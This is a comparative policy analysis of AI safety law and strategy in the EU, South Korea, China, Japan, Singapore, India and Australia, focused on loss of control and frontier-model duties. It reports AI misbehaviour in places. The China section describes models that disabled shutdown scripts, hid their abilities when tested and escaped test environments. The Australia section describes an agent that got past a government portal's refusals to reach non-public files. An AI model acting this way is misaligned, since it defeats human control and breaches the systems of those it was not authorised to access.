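The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. It classifies AI systems by how they are used and bans the uses it considers riskiest. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these include manipulative techniques, social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images, and most systems that read emotions at work or in school. A company that breaks a ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

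The second class, high-risk systems, covers AI for recruitment, credit decisions, education, policing, migration and the courts, as well as AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Their makers must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable training data and keep records. They must also build the system to be accurate, secure and open to human oversight. A third class carries only transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot. The Act imposes almost no requirements on most other AI, such as spam filters.

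The same software can change class depending on its use. A company that uses a language model to write advertisements has few duties, but if it uses the same model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, that tool is high-risk. These classes concern harms to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so this part of the Act covers safety in the middle and wide senses. Human oversight of the ranking tool means that someone in the personnel department can overrule it.

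### Extra duties for the most capable models

Sorting by use works badly for a model that millions of people use for different things, because its developer can't foresee every use. The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models. All developers of these models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers have further duties if their model poses "systemic risk", which is the risk that a highly capable model will cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

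The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities are comparable to those of models above it. Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack. Training computation is only a rough guide to danger, but developers can estimate it before they know what a model can do.

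None of these duties mentions alignment, but the Act's preamble does. It repeats almost word for word the Bletchley declaration's phrase about control and alignment with human intent, and adds the risk of models copying themselves or training other models. AGORA's annotators would ignore this passage because it isn't operative text, even though it explains part of the duties' purpose.

### Loss of control in the code of practice

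The Commission published the details in a code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, and others have to show this another way. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which applies to models with systemic risk.

That chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The possible sources it lists cover almost all of safety in the narrow sense, and include misalignment with human intent or values, deception, self-replication, power-seeking and a model's resistance to having its goals changed.

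A developer following the code first writes a framework that sets out what level of each risk it would find unacceptable. It then works out how a particular model could cause harm, tests the model, and compares the results with those levels. If the risk is too high, the developer has to add safeguards or hold the model back. Before release, it reports all this to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI. The weakness is that each company sets its own levels, so two companies could get the same test results and reach opposite decisions.

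The code also requires developers to consider a model's tendencies, including misalignment, and what its tools and access would let it do, as well as its capabilities. These three factors correspond closely to the three conditions for loss of control in the International AI Safety Report. The incident reporting rules also cover loss of control. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights to somewhere outside the developer's control.

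### The timetable after the delay

In July 2026, the EU amended the Act for the first time with a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation postponed the high-risk duties, and entered into force six days before they were due to start. The dates below come from Legal 500 and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| Part of the Act | Applies from |
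|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| The Commission's power to fine developers of those models | 2 August 2026 |
| Chatbot disclosure and deepfake labels | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks for generative systems already on the market in August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| New bans on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
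| High-risk uses such as recruitment and credit | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The delay to the AI Act applied almost entirely to duties concerning safety in the middle and wide senses. The duties that cover loss of control kept their dates, so the EU has not put off regulating frontier models.

According to Legal 500, the duties will cover a high-risk system already on the market when they start only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although stricter terms apply to systems meant for public authorities. The delay therefore gives companies 16 more months to release recruitment tools that the duties may never cover.

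When the Commission proposed the delay, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that companies needed standards and guidelines before the duties began and that the delay was "not about backing down", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The standards were late, and so were some of the national authorities. But technology companies had also been lobbying for looser rules, and the US government had raised concerns. The final text sets fixed dates whether or not the standards are ready, so companies could face the same problem in late 2027.

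The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and she was disappointed that the Omnibus did not relax it more. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes the talk of "simplification", "burden reduction" and competitiveness around the Omnibus, but finds the changes more cosmetic than real. Most of the high-risk duties do survive, but there are some concessions. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that firms with up to 750 employees can now get the simpler paperwork and lower fines that the Act used to reserve for smaller firms. Organisations must now support their staff in learning about AI, where previously they had to ensure that staff knew enough.

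The Omnibus also gave the AI Office new powers, which National Law Review compares to those of European competition regulators. The Office can inspect companies, demand information and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover while an infringement continues.

### Growth language in Brussels

The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 is mainly about computing power, data, skills, and getting European companies to use AI. In it, the Commission promises a network of "AI factories" (supercomputing centres open to start-ups and researchers) and €20 billion for up to five much larger "gigafactories". It also promises to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The plan presents the AI Act mainly as a source of public trust and legal certainty, and as a set of rules that companies need help to follow, which the Commission proposes to provide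 through a help desk.

This is close to how Canada's strategy treats safety, again partly because of the type of document. But the European Commission's *AI Act* page introduces the law itself as a framework that both addresses the risks of AI and "positions Europe to play a leading role globally".

The 2025 study by Golpayegani and colleagues gives some quantitative evidence of how the themes in EU documents on AI changed over time. Four of the eight documents it analysed came from an expert group that advised the Commission in 2019 and 2020. The others were the Act, two sets of guidelines on it and the code of practice. Software grouped the documents' sentences, and two specialists in EU policy labelled the groups with 100 themes. The dominant themes shifted from ethical AI, data governance and risks to vulnerable people in the earlier documents to enforcement, documentation and risk assessment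 in the later ones. Golpayegani and colleagues call this a move from "aspirational ethical AI" to "operationalised legal AI". Risk and data protection stayed prominent throughout, while environmental effects and the future of work faded.

Much of that shift probably comes from comparing advice with law. An expert group without legal powers can write about ethics in general, but a regulation has to set out inspections and documentation. The themes that faded, such as energy use and jobs, are more interesting because legislators could have written duties about them but mostly didn't.

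The study is less useful on safety in particular. "Safety and security" is a key theme of two of the expert group's documents and of the code, but it is not among the 21 key themes listed for the Act. The Act's list does include risk, oversight and cybersecurity, so the software and the specialists may have labelled safety content with those themes instead. Loss of control isn't a key theme of any of the eight documents, although it is one of the code's four named risks. The code produced only 12 groups of sentences, compared with 70 for the Act, so sentences about loss of control could easily have ended up in a group about risk in general. The corpus also leaves out the AI Continent plan, so it can't show whether growth has displaced safety in EU policy as a whole.

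### South Korea's joint aims

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. According to Venture Square's *The Basic AI Act*, the aims in its first article are protecting people's rights, improving their lives and "strengthening national competitiveness", through the sound development of AI and a foundation of trust.

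Kim Kyeong-man, who runs AI policy at South Korea's science ministry, told reporters that more than 80% of the AI Basic Act's provisions promote the industry, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도 규제 아냐* (2026). These provisions cover research, training data, start-ups and data centres. Few governments have calculated the emphasis of their own laws in this way. The share of provisions is a weak measure, though, because one article on safety could cost companies more than ten articles on grants could give them, and Kim was trying to reassure companies at the time. His colleague Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister, compared the trust provisions to the brakes on a car in ZDNet Korea's *글로벌진출 위해 AI신뢰 갖춰야...정부, 기업 지원하겠다* (2026).

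The Act has three sets of duties. The first is to label AI-generated content. The second applies to very powerful models, which the government calls "high-performance" AI. The third applies to "high-impact" AI, which could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights.

### A safety duty without a model

The duty for high-performance AI comes closest to the narrow sense. Legislators introduced it with the possibility of uncontrollable AI in mind, according to the daily 경향신문's *22일 세계 첫 ‘AI 기본법’ 전면 시행…‘미완의 출발’*. A company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must also report the results to the science minister, according to a commentary by NYCU, a Taiwanese university, that likens the duty to a vetoed Californian bill on frontier models. The duty covers risks and incidents in general, so a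 company could meet it without testing whether its model deceives people, unless the ministry's detailed rules required such a test.

South Korea's duty applies only to systems that meet three conditions, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박…"AI 산업 진흥·신뢰 우선* (2026). The system must have been trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, use the most advanced technology, and be likely to affect basic rights widely and seriously. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore have systemic-risk duties in Europe but no duty of this kind in South Korea.

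In January 2026, the government said that no model anywhere met the conditions. Ryu said the duty was there in case superintelligence arrived suddenly, and that no AI had yet been trained with about 10²⁶ operations. The second claim is doubtful, because outside estimates had put xAI's Grok 4 above that figure in 2025, and developers have released much more capable models since. The government could still argue that such models fail one of the other two conditions, but it would be odd to say that the world's leading models don't use the most advanced technology.

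South Korea can claim to be the first country to bring a comprehensive AI law fully into force. Its officials also described the country's safety obligations for frontier AI as a world first, The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports. The article contrasts these obligations with an EU law that regulates AI by its applications, but it leaves out the EU's duties for models with systemic risk, which also use a computing threshold and had applied for more than five months by then.

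### Who counts as high-impact

As in the EU, whether an AI system counts as high-impact depends on how it is used. The ten areas covered include energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear plants, criminal investigation, hiring, loans and transport. A company has to decide for itself, before launch, whether its system qualifies. If it does, the company must manage the risks, be able to explain the main criteria behind the system's results, protect users and provide human supervision.

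The ministry and practising lawyers disagree about what takes a system out of the high-impact class. In January, an official said that a hiring system would not be high-impact if the personnel department made the final decision. A lawyer's column, 정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, warns that a person's name on the approval form is unlikely to be enough if that person just copies the AI's ranking. The ministry's guidelines take into account how far people really intervene, which supports the lawyer's view. Under the official's version, an applicant whom software had ranked last would have little protection in South Korea, while the same software would be high-risk in the European Union once the duties there begin.

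By September, companies had asked the ministry to settle only about ten such cases, according to 서울신문's *[단독] 생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다* (2026). The ministry is rewriting its guidelines and aims internally to finish by January 2027, or by mid-2027 at the latest. 조 reports in *한경협 "사내 업무용 AI 규제 명확히 해야"…19개 개선 건의* that the Federation of Korean Industries, a business lobby, sent the ministry 19 requests in October, including one to clarify whether the law covers AI that a company builds for its own staff. 김 (2026) reports in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* that a lawyer at a Seoul firm complained in November of the same uncertainty, and of a lack of procedures for deciding who is liable when an AI agent causes an accident.

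The law's duties already apply, but enforcement has hardly begun. The South Korean government promised a grace period of at least a year, in which it will investigate or fine companies only in exceptional cases such as deaths or grave violations of rights. After the grace period, a company that ignores an order to correct a breach can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,300). That sum is trivial for a large AI company, so the law depends heavily on companies wanting to comply. The penalties apply to developers and businesses that offer AI services, not to ordinary users (Cho, 2026, *Could you be fined for AI content?*).

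Civil society groups wanted a different law. Kim Ha-na, of an association of progressive lawyers, objected that this one gives no rights to people affected by AI decisions and bans no uses of AI.

### Korean politics after the incidents of 2026

Lawmakers sought to amend the Act within months, introducing nine amendments between late June and early August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would let the state designate models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Another would make companies define in advance what an AI agent may do. Others would loosen the rules, for example by exempting simple photo editing from labelling.

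오마이뉴스's *쏟아지는 AI 입법에... 정부, 일관된 '입법 틀' 마련* reports that lawmakers in the current parliament had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI by 19 October, and that the national AI strategy committee sorted 274 of them into four groups.

| Purpose of the bill | Bills | Share of the 274 |
|---|---|---|
| Developing AI | 67 | 24% |
| Spreading its use | 90 | 33% |
| Safety and trust | 15 | 5% |
| Preventing misuse | 102 | 37% |

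The committee labels 5% of the bills as safety, but the share is 43% if misuse also counts. These are proposals, and most may never pass.

South Korean ministers have also begun to talk more about loss of control, without becoming less ambitious. In September the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, rejected calls to slow AI development, saying that South Korea was in no position to do so. In October he told parliament that people needed a means of control, such as a "kill switch", because an AI system with a mission doesn't stop, according to 이 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈, 아모데이 AI 위험 경고에 "이율배반적*. Kim Woo-young, the lawmaker questioning him, thought control was more important than alignment. In November the strategy committee set up a task force on superintelligence, which is due to propose ten priorities by June 2027.

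### China's binding rules on content

China has no single AI law like those of the European Union and South Korea. Its most important binding rules are the 2023 measures on generative AI, which apply to anyone offering such a service to the public in China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites people to subvert the state, damages national unity, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or spreads false information. The measures also cover discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment, and its provider must register the algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

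The measures mainly address dangers to social stability and the authority of the state. They apply to models the public can use and exempt research and internal use, because a model the public can't use is unlikely to spread a rumour. They are poorly suited to preventing loss of control, since an AI agent can break into somebody's network while its developer is still testing it.

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, address deception. Providers must put visible labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video that might mislead people, and hidden labels in the files' metadata. Online platforms must check for these labels and flag content that seems to be AI-generated. The EU and South Korea have similar duties, and the three jurisdictions are closest on this subject. But a label also makes it easier to trace who produced a post, which has different consequences in a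 country that punishes political speech.

### Loss of control in China's safety frameworks

The best statement of what Chinese officials and their advisers currently count as AI safety is a framework rather than a law. It comes from TC260, the committee that writes the country's cybersecurity standards under the guidance of the internet regulator. TC260 has published a new version every September since 2024.

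The first version of China's framework mentioned AI becoming self-aware and escaping human control only as an extreme scenario, alongside job losses and the electricity use of data centres, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The second version made preventing loss of control one of its principles. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that it showed growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai, said the second version was meant to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity (China Daily, 2025).

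TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is far more concrete. It describes models that disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, models that hid their abilities when they detected a test, and models that broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. It warns that AI may be starting to improve itself, and asks whether the speed and direction of progress could exceed what people can foresee and control. An appendix covers managing risks from AI agents. A coder using a narrow definition of safety would mark many of these passages as safety-related.

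Other parts of the framework cover bias, privacy, false outputs, robots that injure people, and hacking, which belong to different senses of safety. The framework also lists export controls by "individual countries" as a safety risk because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software, a concern that fits none of the three senses. Such a list is less strange in Chinese than in translation, because the word *anquan* means both safety and security.

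Even "alignment" has more than one meaning in the framework. One passage says that poor safety alignment during training can leave a model unable to recognise its safety rules reliably, which is close to how researchers elsewhere use the term. Another says that bad training data disturbs the alignment of a model's values and may lead it to produce illegal information. Chinese law bans a good deal of political speech, so a model that described a protest accurately could count as misaligned in this second sense. Developers can use much the same techniques to stop a model from describing a protest as to stop it from helping someone build a bomb, and a search for the word "alignment" would not separate the two uses.

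### From guidance to binding rules

The framework itself has no penalties, so its passages on loss of control could be partly for show. TC260 publishes it in both Chinese and English, and the Chinese government uses it in diplomacy. The day after the third version came out, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun cited it while calling for a UN-led system of global AI governance, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

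China's rules for AI agents are better evidence of concern. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that three government bodies issued a policy in May 2026 that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. Under the policy, developers are to get better at noticing, blocking and reversing improper behaviour by agents, and users are to keep the final decision. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. If the standard keeps the framework's examples of deception and broken sandboxes, addressing loss of control will become a legal duty in China too.

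Chinese leaders do not see this as a reason to build AI more slowly. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that officials generally treat AI as powerful but governable, and that state media have called American proposals to slow down a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. Framework 3.0 gives development and safety equal weight in one clause, then makes innovation the first priority.

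The "AI Plus" plan, which China's cabinet issued in August 2025, is about adoption. It aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential use by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Safety is the last of its eight supporting measures, and the plan mentions the risks of opaque models, false outputs and discrimination, but not loss of control. The plan differs from the framework much as Canada's strategy differs from its safety institute.

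Safety is one of 13 points in China's global governance action plan of July 2025, alongside others such as computing infrastructure, open data, energy use and help for poorer countries. The plan proposes international cooperation on risk assessment, sharing information about threats and a widely accepted safety framework. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the same time, and Framework 3.0 now names that body as a place to agree on rules. Through these proposals, the Chinese government, which objects to export controls, can discuss safety without accepting limits set by its rivals.

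The table compares the main rules, and includes Framework 3.0 although it is only guidance.

| Rule | Harm named | Who bears the duty | Trigger | Highest penalty | Alignment or loss of control mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, banned and high-risk uses | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | Makers and professional users of the system | The use | €35 million or 7% of turnover for banned uses; €15 million or 3% for high-risk ones | No |
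| EU, models with systemic risk | Large-scale harm to health, security, rights or society | The model's developer | Over 10²⁵ operations in training, or designation by the Commission | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Both, in the Act's preamble and the code of practice |
| South Korea, high-performance AI | Serious harm to society from very advanced AI | Developers and AI service companies | At least 10²⁶ operations, plus two other conditions | 30 million won, after ignoring an order | Not in the duty, but loss of control was a reason for it |
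| South Korea, high-impact AI | Harm to life, safety or basic rights | Developers and AI service companies | Use in one of ten areas, with serious risk | 30 million won, after ignoring an order | No |
| China, generative AI measures | Threats to the state and social order, false information, discrimination | Providers of the service | Offering it to the public in China | Penalties under existing laws, or suspension of the service | No |
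| China, labelling rules | Deception by AI-generated content | Providers and online platforms | Generating or spreading such content | Penalties under existing laws | No |
| China, Framework 3.0 | Nearly all of the above, plus hacking, export controls and AI escaping control | Developers, providers and users | None, as it is guidance | None | Both |

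## Safety framed as a condition of adoption: Japan, Singapore, India and Australia

A government can also present safety as good for business. The argument is that people and companies will use AI only if they trust it, and will trust it only if it is safe, so a country that wants the economic benefits has to deal with the risks. Canada makes this argument in its strategy, as do the governments of Japan, Singapore, India and Australia. Those four have relied mostly on guidance, testing and existing laws, but Australia announced in November 2026 that it would impose binding duties on frontier developers.

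The argument works well for ordinary products. A hospital that doubts a program for reading X-rays will not buy it. If an independent test shows that the program rarely misses a tumour, the hospital may change its mind, and then patients are safer and the maker earns more. But advertising could also raise the hospital's trust without making the program more reliable, and a fault that nobody has noticed does not reduce trust.

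### Japan: a plan to dispel anxiety

Japan's 2025 AI law requires the government to draw up a national plan, write guidelines for companies, and study and respond to the risks. It sets no fines. The first such plan, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), aims to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". According to a summary by the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026), the plan responds to low use of AI by Japanese people and businesses and to investment that is falling behind.

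In the plan, the government lists risks such as false outputs, discrimination, crime, disinformation and cyber attacks, and accepts that people are understandably worried about them. It wants to "dispel public anxiety" by making AI safe and trustworthy, so that people will try it. It also hopes to sell trustworthy AI abroad. Japan has invested less in AI than its rivals, but the government thinks it can compete on trustworthiness, for which it believes the country is already admired.

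In *Trustworthy AI Is the Goal in the Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), Miho Tanabe of the Daiwa Institute of Research compared the plan's idea of trustworthy AI with the OECD AI Principles and found a strong emphasis on human-centred values, fairness, robustness and safety. These are the wide and middle senses of safety. The plan gives no figures on how much of Japan's low use of AI is due to anxiety. It also attributes low use to "insufficient understanding" of what AI can do and of its risks, which an information campaign could improve without making any system safer.

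After less than seven months, the Cabinet replaced this plan with *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026). The two plans are unusually easy to compare because the same law required both and they have almost the same structure. The main change is the second plan's attention to AI agents. The government now considers the risks "considerably more complex and serious". Its examples are large failures caused by chains of malfunctions, uncertainty about who is responsible for an agent's actions, and cyber attacks that agents plan and carry out themselves.

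The Japan AI Safety Institute, which tested how language models compare safety documents, is responsible for examining frontier models. In the first plan, the government promised to roughly double the institute's staff, using the British institute's staff of about 200 as the benchmark. Under the second plan, the institute is to evaluate highly capable frontier models to deter threats to national security, and to collect and share information about incidents. The government also intends to use such models to look for weaknesses in its own systems.

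Neither plan's governance section mentions misalignment or loss of control. The second plan's comes closest, calling for technical standards that build "control functions" into the design of models. It does not require developers to submit their models for testing, but the government promises to keep reviewing its systems, including the 2025 law, so it could add this requirement later.

The government became keener on adoption at the same time. The second plan adds a principle that everyone should be willing to try things first without expecting to get everything right. It reports that 180,000 government employees are using the state's own AI platform, but that Japan had nevertheless fallen further behind other growing countries in AI use by 2025. More concern about risk therefore did not come at the expense of growth. If trust is what makes people adopt AI, a government has no reason to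 treat safety and growth as conflicting goals.

### Singapore: tests that companies run themselves

Singapore's government acted on this argument in 2022 by launching AI Verify, a testing framework and software kit that companies can use to check an AI system against 11 principles, including fairness, explainability and robustness. Some checks are technical tests, and others assess whether the company has followed suitable procedures. The company can show the resulting report to customers. AI Verify sets no pass mark and does not guarantee that a system is safe, so the report helps buyers only if they understand the results.

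The original kit was not designed for large language models. Project Moonshot, which followed in 2024, combines standard sets of test questions with red-teaming. The government has since paired companies that use generative AI with specialist testing firms, partly to learn how to test a whole application usefully. A model that scores well on general tests can still give a bank's customers wrong answers if the bank connects it to out-of-date documents.

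The governance frameworks are voluntary too. Singapore published its first in 2019, one for generative AI in 2024 and one for AI agents in January 2026. The last of these advises organisations to do four things:

- limit the risks in advance, for example by restricting which tools and data an agent can reach;
- make particular people accountable for it, with points at which a person has to approve an action;
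- test the agent before use and monitor it afterwards;
- tell users what it can do and train them to use it responsibly.

This practical advice covers agents that take unauthorised actions. But it is mainly for organisations that deploy agents, so it is less useful when a developer's agent causes problems during training.

Singapore has dealt with severe risks mostly through research. In April 2025 it brought together scientists from several countries, including the United States and China, who agreed on research priorities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) sorts these priorities into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. It covers dangerous capabilities and loss of control, and identifies subjects on which competing companies and countries could cooperate without losing an advantage.

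Even this document starts from adoption, though it is much closer to the narrow sense than AI Verify is. It argues that a trusted ecosystem "helps people embrace AI with confidence" and leaves the most room for innovation while avoiding a backlash. It lists research priorities but does not oblige anyone to do the research or act on the findings. Singapore's AI safety institute, based at Nanyang Technological University, does some of this research and has tested models jointly with Japan's institute. In September 2026, Singapore also backed an international call for control of frontier models, which went further than its domestic frameworks.

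### India: trust first, then innovation over restraint

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published the India AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. They rest on seven principles, which the government calls sutras. The first is that trust is the foundation, because "without trust, innovation and adoption will stagnate". The third, "innovation over restraint", is that responsible innovation should take priority over caution, other things being equal. The seventh covers safety, resilience and sustainability, though the order may not be a ranking. The first and third principles could conflict, for example if a company wanted to release a useful model before anyone had finished testing it.

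The guidelines' drafting committee saw no need for a separate AI law at that stage, arguing that existing laws already cover many of the risks. For example, using a deepfake to impersonate someone can violate the Information Technology Act and the criminal code, and the data protection law governs the use of personal data to train models. The committee preferred to fill gaps with targeted amendments. The government followed this approach in February 2026, when it changed rules under the Information Technology Act to require labels on AI-generated content.

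Existing law is suited to harms with a victim and a culprit. It is less useful against a dangerous model that has not yet hurt anyone, because courts and regulators usually act after harm has occurred. The committee did include loss of control among the risks to consider, and it recommended a risk assessment framework suited to Indian conditions and a national database of AI incidents. The database would help officials notice a pattern of small failures before a large one occurs.

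The IndiaAI Safety Institute, which the government announced in January 2025, is responsible for the technical side. It is a network of universities and other partners, and its early projects included detecting deepfakes and reducing bias. Under the guidelines, it would also advise on safety and help develop tests. India has named severe risks and assigned an institute to study them, but the guidelines themselves do not require developers of frontier models to do anything. The declaration from the New Delhi summit reflects much the same outlook.

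### Australia before the breach

In 2024, Australia's industry minister, Ed Husic, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, including testing, record-keeping and human oversight. The government shelved them when it released its National AI Plan in December 2025. Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, reported that this gave business what it wanted.

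*Keep Australians safe*, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' chapter on safety in the plan, gives the clearest statement of the argument in any of the four countries: Australia cannot seize the economic opportunities of AI "if people do not trust it". The department's remedy was to apply existing laws on consumer protection, privacy, medical devices and online safety, and leave each regulator to deal with AI in its own field. It also blamed slow adoption on companies' uncertainty about liability, and promised to explain how the law applied to them.

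The plan also created an AI Safety Institute that could test models and advise regulators. It would examine "upstream" risks, which come from a model's capabilities and how its developer built it, such as an ability to break into computer networks. It would also examine "downstream" harms, which people suffer when somebody uses the model, such as money stolen from a bank account. National security agencies would work with other countries on emerging threats, including the prospect of artificial general intelligence. The plan therefore covered severe risks but gave developers no new duties to reduce them.

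Ministers maintained this position in July 2026, when six of them signed the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, a joint release on making AI work better for Australians, including young people. Capital Brief quotes a government statement that countries which get safety right would be "building the trust needed for people and businesses to confidently adopt" AI. The priorities included a review of consumer law and a framework for automated decisions by government agencies. In an article on the website of Kate Chaney (2026), an independent member of parliament, the assistant technology minister Andrew Charlton treated frontier risks separately from everyday harms. He said the government would pursue safety "through every relevant agency and regulator" rather than through a single body.

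The Australian government had already begun to tighten its approach to AI. In the Australian Labor Party's *AI in Australia's interests*, ministers promised a set of Australian Standards for AI with clear rules. The government created an Office of AI in July to oversee their design, and parliament set up a committee on AI in August. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the government had toughened its language on regulation before news of the breach, and was preparing AI laws to start in 2027.

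### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for information on public spending on medicines tried a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal refused some of its requests. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent then got around the blocks and reached files that were not public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer".

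The damage was small. OpenAI found that the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but found no sign that it had seen patient records. Early news stories reported breaches at four or more government websites, but Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent's visits to the other three seemed entirely normal. The Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described the incident as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

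Nobody had told the agent to break in. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) describes it as a prototype that got past its safeguards during training. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend", which makes this a small but real case of misalignment, though not of loss of control. OpenAI noticed the intrusion only in August, and the Australian government's systems did not detect it. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, in a message to a general inbox that staff checked once a day.

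The public learned of the breach two weeks later. By then, Australia had joined Singapore and more than 20 other countries in a call, started by the leaders of Finland and Norway, for control of frontier models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026), the government used the breach to strengthen its case for joining.

### What the incident changed

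On 10 November, the Australian government announced that it would legislate binding duties for developers of frontier models. The table compares its proposals with the plan from the previous December. The later details come from Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

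| | National AI Plan, December 2025 | Proposals, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main instrument | Existing laws and voluntary guidance | Binding standards for frontier developers, alongside existing laws |
| Enforcement | Each regulator in its own field | A new AI safety regulator |
| AI Safety Institute | Tests models, shares information, advises | Also carries out the independent assessments that developers must allow |
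| Developers' duties | None specific to frontier models | Keep security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish a safety framework, follow updated standards |
| Penalties | Those in existing laws | "Significant penalties", with the amounts undecided |

The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the breach. One is to consider compulsory reporting, within a time limit, of misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents caused by agents. Another is to look at changes to criminal law, which might include a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that develops a harmful model without taking reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Under such an offence, prosecutors would not have to prove that somebody at the company intended the break-in.

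Binding standards of some kind were probably coming even without the breach, and other break-ins by AI agents had alarmed governments in the same months. The new regulator is more clearly a result of the breach, since Charlton had ruled out relying on a single agency four months earlier, and so is the emphasis on reporting. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the parliamentary committee cited the breach in October when it asked for independent experts inside leading AI companies. Piper Alderman found that all six proposed duties matched recommendations in the committee's letter. OpenAI told the committee that it would support compulsory reporting of similar incidents.

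The Australian government's reason for acting on safety changed much less than its methods. Albanese said in November that Australia wanted to benefit from AI and that "social licence" (public acceptance of the industry) "is absolutely critical". EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that the government intends the new duties to build trust and attract investment. The government had used the same argument for voluntary guidance a year earlier, and it can justify either guidance or duties, depending on how worried the public is.

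The government has not yet published a bill for these proposals, set a starting date or defined a frontier company. The committee's final report, published around the start of December with 46 recommendations, adds some detail. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the report suggests giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" to a developer's systems. Developers that train models abroad, as the leading ones do, could meet the requirement through the international network of safety institutes.

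The committee also wants to stop regulators from penalising companies on the basis of what they are required to report about a possible intrusion. Regulators could still investigate independently. This would make companies more willing to report quickly, but it would also make some of them harder to punish. The trade-off seems reasonable after an incident that went unreported for months, but the government's announcement of the six duties did not mention the proposal.

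### Dangers that do not put customers off

The trust argument has brought safety into parts of government that might otherwise ignore it. Consumer agencies, medical regulators and business ministries all have a reason to care whether AI products work. The argument also helps protect safety work when a government's priorities shift towards growth, because ministers can keep the testing programme and describe it as support for industry.

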